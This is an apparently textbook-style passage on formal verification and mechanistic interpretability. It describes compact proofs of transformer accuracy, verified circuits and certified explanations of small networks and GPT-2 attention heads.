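A certificate for a complete list of explanations would also need a proof that none is missing. The search for all the loan explanations ended when no set of features satisfied the four rules it had collected. A SAT solver can record a proof, in the LRAT format, that no such set exists.

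Marques-Silva's survey notes that the initial work on certified explanations covered only monotonic classifiers, and leaves other models to future research. No explainer for neural networks appears to produce a complete certificate yet. The necessary parts exist for small ReLU networks, because VeriX can use Marabou, which can write a certificate for a "proved" answer. VeriX would have to save the certificate for its last successful query, along with the counterexamples it already finds.

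Larger networks pose the same obstacle here as in ordinary verification, because the fastest verifiers do not output the multipliers. Explanation queries also tend to be borderline, so rounding is more likely to make an exact checker reject the last proof or a counterexample fail in the deployed program.

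## Using explanations to make proofs shorter

Explainers rely on verifiers, but an explanation can also make a proof easier to find. In the earlier example with 100 copies of the small network, noticing that the copies don't interact cut the proof from about 384 million cases to 200. In a trained network, somebody has to discover such structure first. Mechanistic interpretability tries to do this by reverse-engineering the network's weights into an algorithm that people can follow. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether such understanding shortens proofs.

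### A transformer that returns the largest number

The group trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. Each transformer had one attention head and no ReLU layers. On average, they were right on 99.92% of all inputs.

Gross and colleagues sought to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs, which is a global property, unlike local robustness. Each proof consists of a program that computes the bound from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the bound never exceeds the true accuracy. Because the argument is short compared with the record of the computation, they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

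The simplest proof runs the transformer on all 16.8 million sequences. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) operations. Each extra number in the sequence multiplies the count of sequences by 64, and the group could run this proof only for sequences of up to four numbers.

### How understanding shortens the proof

The trained transformers use a simple algorithm. The attention head's score for a number rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by one, and hardly depends on anything else in the sequence. After the softmax, each number therefore gets about 3.4 times the weight of the next lower integer. The head copies the numbers it reads to the output in proportion to their weights. For the sequence 10, 50, 49, 20, it gives 50 about 77% of the weight and 49 nearly all the rest, so the answer is 50.

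The first shortcut works because attention computes a weighted average. If neither of two smaller numbers alone can make the transformer answer incorrectly, a mixture of them can't either. For the sequence 60, 17, 3, 42, the program only has to check sequences made from 60, 42 and at most one of the other two numbers. About 87,000 combinations of three numbers then cover all 16.8 million sequences. The program also computes the effect of each part of the transformer once and reuses it. This "cubic" proof takes 2^25 operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and proves that the average accuracy is at least 95.3%. The bound is below the true accuracy because the program counts a sequence as wrong if any of its simpler versions fails.

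The next shortcut relies on the head giving more weight to larger numbers. A number ten below the maximum gets only about four millionths of the maximum's weight, so what the head copies from it hardly matters. The program can group all such numbers and assume the worst effect any of them could have. This reduces the proof to 2^21 operations, but the proven accuracy falls to 70.2%.

Even that figure depends on an adjustment made before the program minimises the parts of a sum separately. Suppose it has to find the minimum of 10y + (z − 10y), where y and z are each 0 or 1. The true minimum is 0, but minimising the two parts separately gives −10, because it uses y = 0 in the first and y = 1 in the second. Interval bounds produce the same kind of error. Moving the average of the second part over z, which is 0.5 − 10y, into the first part cancels the y terms in both, and the separate minima then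 add up to 0. Without this step, the proven accuracy drops to 34.9%.

The head's scores also form a 64 × 64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head can read. Every row rises in the same way, so the table is almost a single repeated pattern. Singular values measure the strength of the patterns in a table, and the largest here is about 620 times the second largest. A program that keeps only this pattern and bounds the remainder proves an accuracy of at least 67.5%. The total amount of computation doesn't fall, because the group found no similar shortcut for the copying step.

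The last column of the table shows how many free parameters are needed to describe the model's behaviour, given the structure the proof assumes.

| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy | Unexplained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Three numbers at a time | 2^25 | 95.31% | 2^14 |
| Small numbers lumped together | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| The same, without moving averages | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
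| Score table reduced to one pattern | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 such strategies and found that shorter proofs consistently gave looser bounds. The bound also depended on how accurate the explanation was. Among proofs of the same length that treat the score table as one pattern, the bound was tighter for transformers whose table was closer to one pattern.

### Small errors that add up

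The score table is a product of several matrices. Simplifying each matrix separately takes less computation than simplifying the finished table, but it led to a useless accuracy bound because the proven limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

A proof has to allow for the worst case in anything it leaves unexplained. If 10,000 unrelated errors of size 0.001 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for a sum of 10. Proving a tighter bound requires showing why the errors partly cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short, human-readable reason exists.

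They suggest that future work could replace worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, is more pessimistic about proofs. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large neural networks unworkable as a long-term goal, and treats the work as a starting point for alternatives.

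### Later case studies

The first transformers studied had no ReLU layers, which are harder to summarise than attention. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers that use a ReLU layer to add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had found that these transformers represent numbers as angles and that the ReLU layer doubles an angle, but had confirmed the doubling only by running the layer on every input.

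Yip and colleagues found that each of the 512 neurons contributes something like the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. Together the rectangles approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ))·cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and k is a frequency the transformer has learned. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. The error of a rectangle approximation depends on the rectangles' positions and widths, so a program can bound it from the weights without trying every pair of inputs. The time needed grows only linearly with the number of parameters, and the bound is informative, meaning that the proven error is smaller than the integral itself.

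*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used proofs to judge competing explanations. The networks it studied take two rearrangements of five objects and return the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier papers had explained such networks differently, but neither explanation led to a useful accuracy bound. Proofs based on a new explanation that combined the two guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and checking them was three times as fast as brute force.

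In this method, the proof program builds an idealised network from the explanation, computes that network's margins, and subtracts an allowance for how much the real network differs from the idealised one. A wrong explanation therefore weakens the bound but doesn't make it false, much as wrong multipliers make a certificate fail rather than prove a false claim.

People had to write all these proofs by hand for one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the work. A crosscoder is a network trained to describe another network's activations, at many layers at once, by a short list of active features. The proof compares this description with the real activations layer by layer. If a layer can multiply an existing error by up to K, then

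error after the layer ≤ K × error before it + new error.

With K = 2 and a new error of 0.1 per layer, the bound after four layers is 1.5. The resulting bounds are useless for whole models, but not within a single ReLU layer.

Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. The researchers therefore added a training penalty that favours crosscoders with one dominant feature per neuron, and tested it on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The penalty raised the dominant feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in the quality of the description. Like certified training, this makes the later proof easier, but it changes the explanation rather than the model.

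### Reading an explanation out of a robustness proof

*Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) examines which neurons a finished proof depends on. The method gives each neuron in the last hidden layer a priority, which is an upper bound on how much slack the proof could lose without that neuron. It then discards neurons as long as the proof still holds. If the proof has slack Λ and no priority exceeds P, the method can discard at least Λ/P neurons, rounded down. For example, with a slack of 2 and priorities of at most 0.1, it can discard at least 20 neurons.

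The method shows what a remaining neuron responds to by averaging the neuron's gradient over the whole input region. It uses an average because the proof covers every input in that region, and an ordinary gradient describes only one.

On the small network m(x1, x2) = 1 + 2·ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 + x2) at radius 0.4, interval bounds prove m ≥ 1 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.2. The first ReLU adds nothing to this bound, so the proof depends only on the second. That neuron's gradient is (1, 1) on half of the square and zero on the other half, so its average is (0.5, 0.5). A picture of this average would show both inputs as equally important, although changing x1 alone can never change the class. A proof can therefore depend on different things than the prediction does, and another verifier might prove the same property from different neurons.

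### Activation patterns as specifications

Explanations of a network's internals can also supply the property to be proved. Proved regions around known inputs seldom contain new inputs, so *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining regions by the network's internal behavior.

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) defines an activation pattern as a record of which ReLUs are on and which are off for an input. A specification normally fixes the states of only some ReLUs. Geng and colleagues extract the patterns with simple statistics, and a verifier then tries to prove that the network assigns the same class to every input with a given pattern.

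On the small network, "the second ReLU is off" is such a specification. It means x1 + x2 < 0, and the margin is then 1 + 2·ReLU(x1), which is at least 1. One neuron's state therefore guarantees class A on half of the input space, including distant points such as (−100, 50). No square around (0, 0) with a radius of 1 or more has this guarantee. The proof is also easier, because a fixed neuron needs no relaxation or split.

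*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for patterns that fix as few neurons as possible. Such a pattern is like an abductive explanation, except that it fixes neuron states instead of input features. In the example, fixing the first ReLU's state would shrink the region without strengthening the guarantee.

The drawback is that the specification comes from the network it is meant to check. If a classifier mistakes snow-covered lorries for ships because both trigger the same neurons, a proof that the whole region gets the label "ship" includes the lorries' wrong label. A pattern also depends on how the network computes its function, so rewriting the neurons can make the pattern meaningless even if no output changes.

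### Circuits with provable guarantees

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for some behaviour. To test a circuit, they replace all activations outside it with fixed values, such as zeros, and compare the circuit's output with the full network's. They usually do this only on sample inputs.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) requires a circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's output at every input in a region. To check this, it joins the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input and uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their logits. The search for a circuit starts from the full network and tries components one at a time, removing each if the verifier can prove that the rest is still faithful. This resembles the deletion algorithm for abductive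 explanations (AXps).

They compared this with a search that checks faithfulness only on samples. The components are neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other three image datasets.

| Data | Sampled circuits: size | Sampled circuits: faithful in the whole region | Proved circuits: size | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
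| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

All the proved circuits are faithful throughout the region, but they have about one to three extra components. The search takes less than a second with sampling and thousands of times longer with proofs.

Fixing activations outside the circuit at zeros or averages is another weakness, because those values may never occur there in normal use. A second guarantee therefore covers any values that inputs in a region could produce for these activations. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found using zeros or averages met this stricter test.

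Removing components one at a time can miss a smaller circuit. Suppose three components compute x2, x1 and x1, and the output is 1 when an odd number of these values are 1. The two copies of x1 cancel, so the output is x2. Removing only one copy breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves the output unchanged. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the circuit must meet both guarantees at once, under conditions that include a patching region at least as large as the input region. The hitting-set duality between AXps and contrastive explanations then carries over to circuits and the sets of components that block them.

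However, a circuit can be guaranteed faithful without being informative. At radius 0.4, the small network's output never differs from 1 by more than 0.8. With δ = 0.8, a circuit that has no neurons and always outputs 1 would therefore count as faithful.

### Explanations of language models

Proofs about explanations have also been applied to parts of language models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small. An earlier study had described both as attending to an earlier occurrence of a repeated word. Across 60 prompts, the first head did this every time and the second did it 36 times. They proved that the first head's behaviour was stable on all 60 prompts when the embeddings changed by up to 0.0005, and proved the same for the second head on only one prompt.

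At a distance of 0.002, the proofs failed for both heads. According to the researchers, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so even the larger change is far smaller than replacing a word. Their results for deeper layers rely on a sampled estimate of the approximation error, with a safety factor, so they are weaker evidence than the first-layer proofs.

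People often interpret a language model through a simpler stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder, which describes one layer's activations with a few labelled features. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* tests whether these descriptions stay the same when a sentence is paraphrased. After one word was replaced with a synonym, GPT-2's 20 strongest features in the worst layer had an overlap of 0.27 with the original 20, which corresponds to eight or nine shared features. After the whole sentence was rephrased, the overlap was 0.05. Part of this change may reflect a real change in the model's behaviour, because GPT-2's own next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-word replacements.

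The researchers therefore also bounded the difference between the stand-in and the model. This difference grows in later layers, and attacks confirm that the growth is not just due to the verifier's loose bounds. Training one autoencoder with the verifier's bounds cut the proven difference by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest. Each proof covers a region built around sampled activations at one layer, and these regions are still too small for the proofs to be combined into one about the whole model.

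### Is a short proof a sign of a good explanation?

In an interview on episode 40 of AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety, Jason Gross describes mechanistic interpretability as compressing explanations of large models, and proofs as a way to measure the compression. In this measure, according to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a tight bound shows that an explanation is accurate, and a short proof shows that it is simple.

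The group-operation networks are the best evidence for this view. Researchers had published two plausible explanations of these networks, and the failure to get a bound from either exposed a gap that later work filled. The measure is also hard to cheat, because the bound is valid whether or not the explanation is correct.

A short proof can still explain very little. A single comparison of the margin with L·ε proves that the small network is robust at radius 0.4, but it doesn't show what the network computes. The measure could be limited to comparing proofs of the same demanding property, such as high accuracy on every input. That would deal with this example, but the results for the largest-number task show that proof technique matters too. Two proofs for that task simplified the small direct contribution that bypasses the attention head. Both took about 2^21 operations and left about the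 same number of parameters unexplained, but one proved an accuracy of 63.3%, while the other, which used a cruder bound on the leftover error, proved about 0.0003%.

The same result shows that a good explanation may yield no proof. The direct contribution is in fact negligible in these transformers, and the bound is near zero only because of the worst-case treatment of what was left over. A useful bound is therefore good evidence for an explanation, but a useless one may mean that the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or that nobody has found a good way to bound its errors.

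The measure also requires a precise statement of what the model should do. Finding the largest of four numbers, computing a remainder and combining rearrangements have exact definitions. Most of the behaviors people want to explain in a language model do not, so there is no accuracy bound to prove, even when someone understands the mechanism well.
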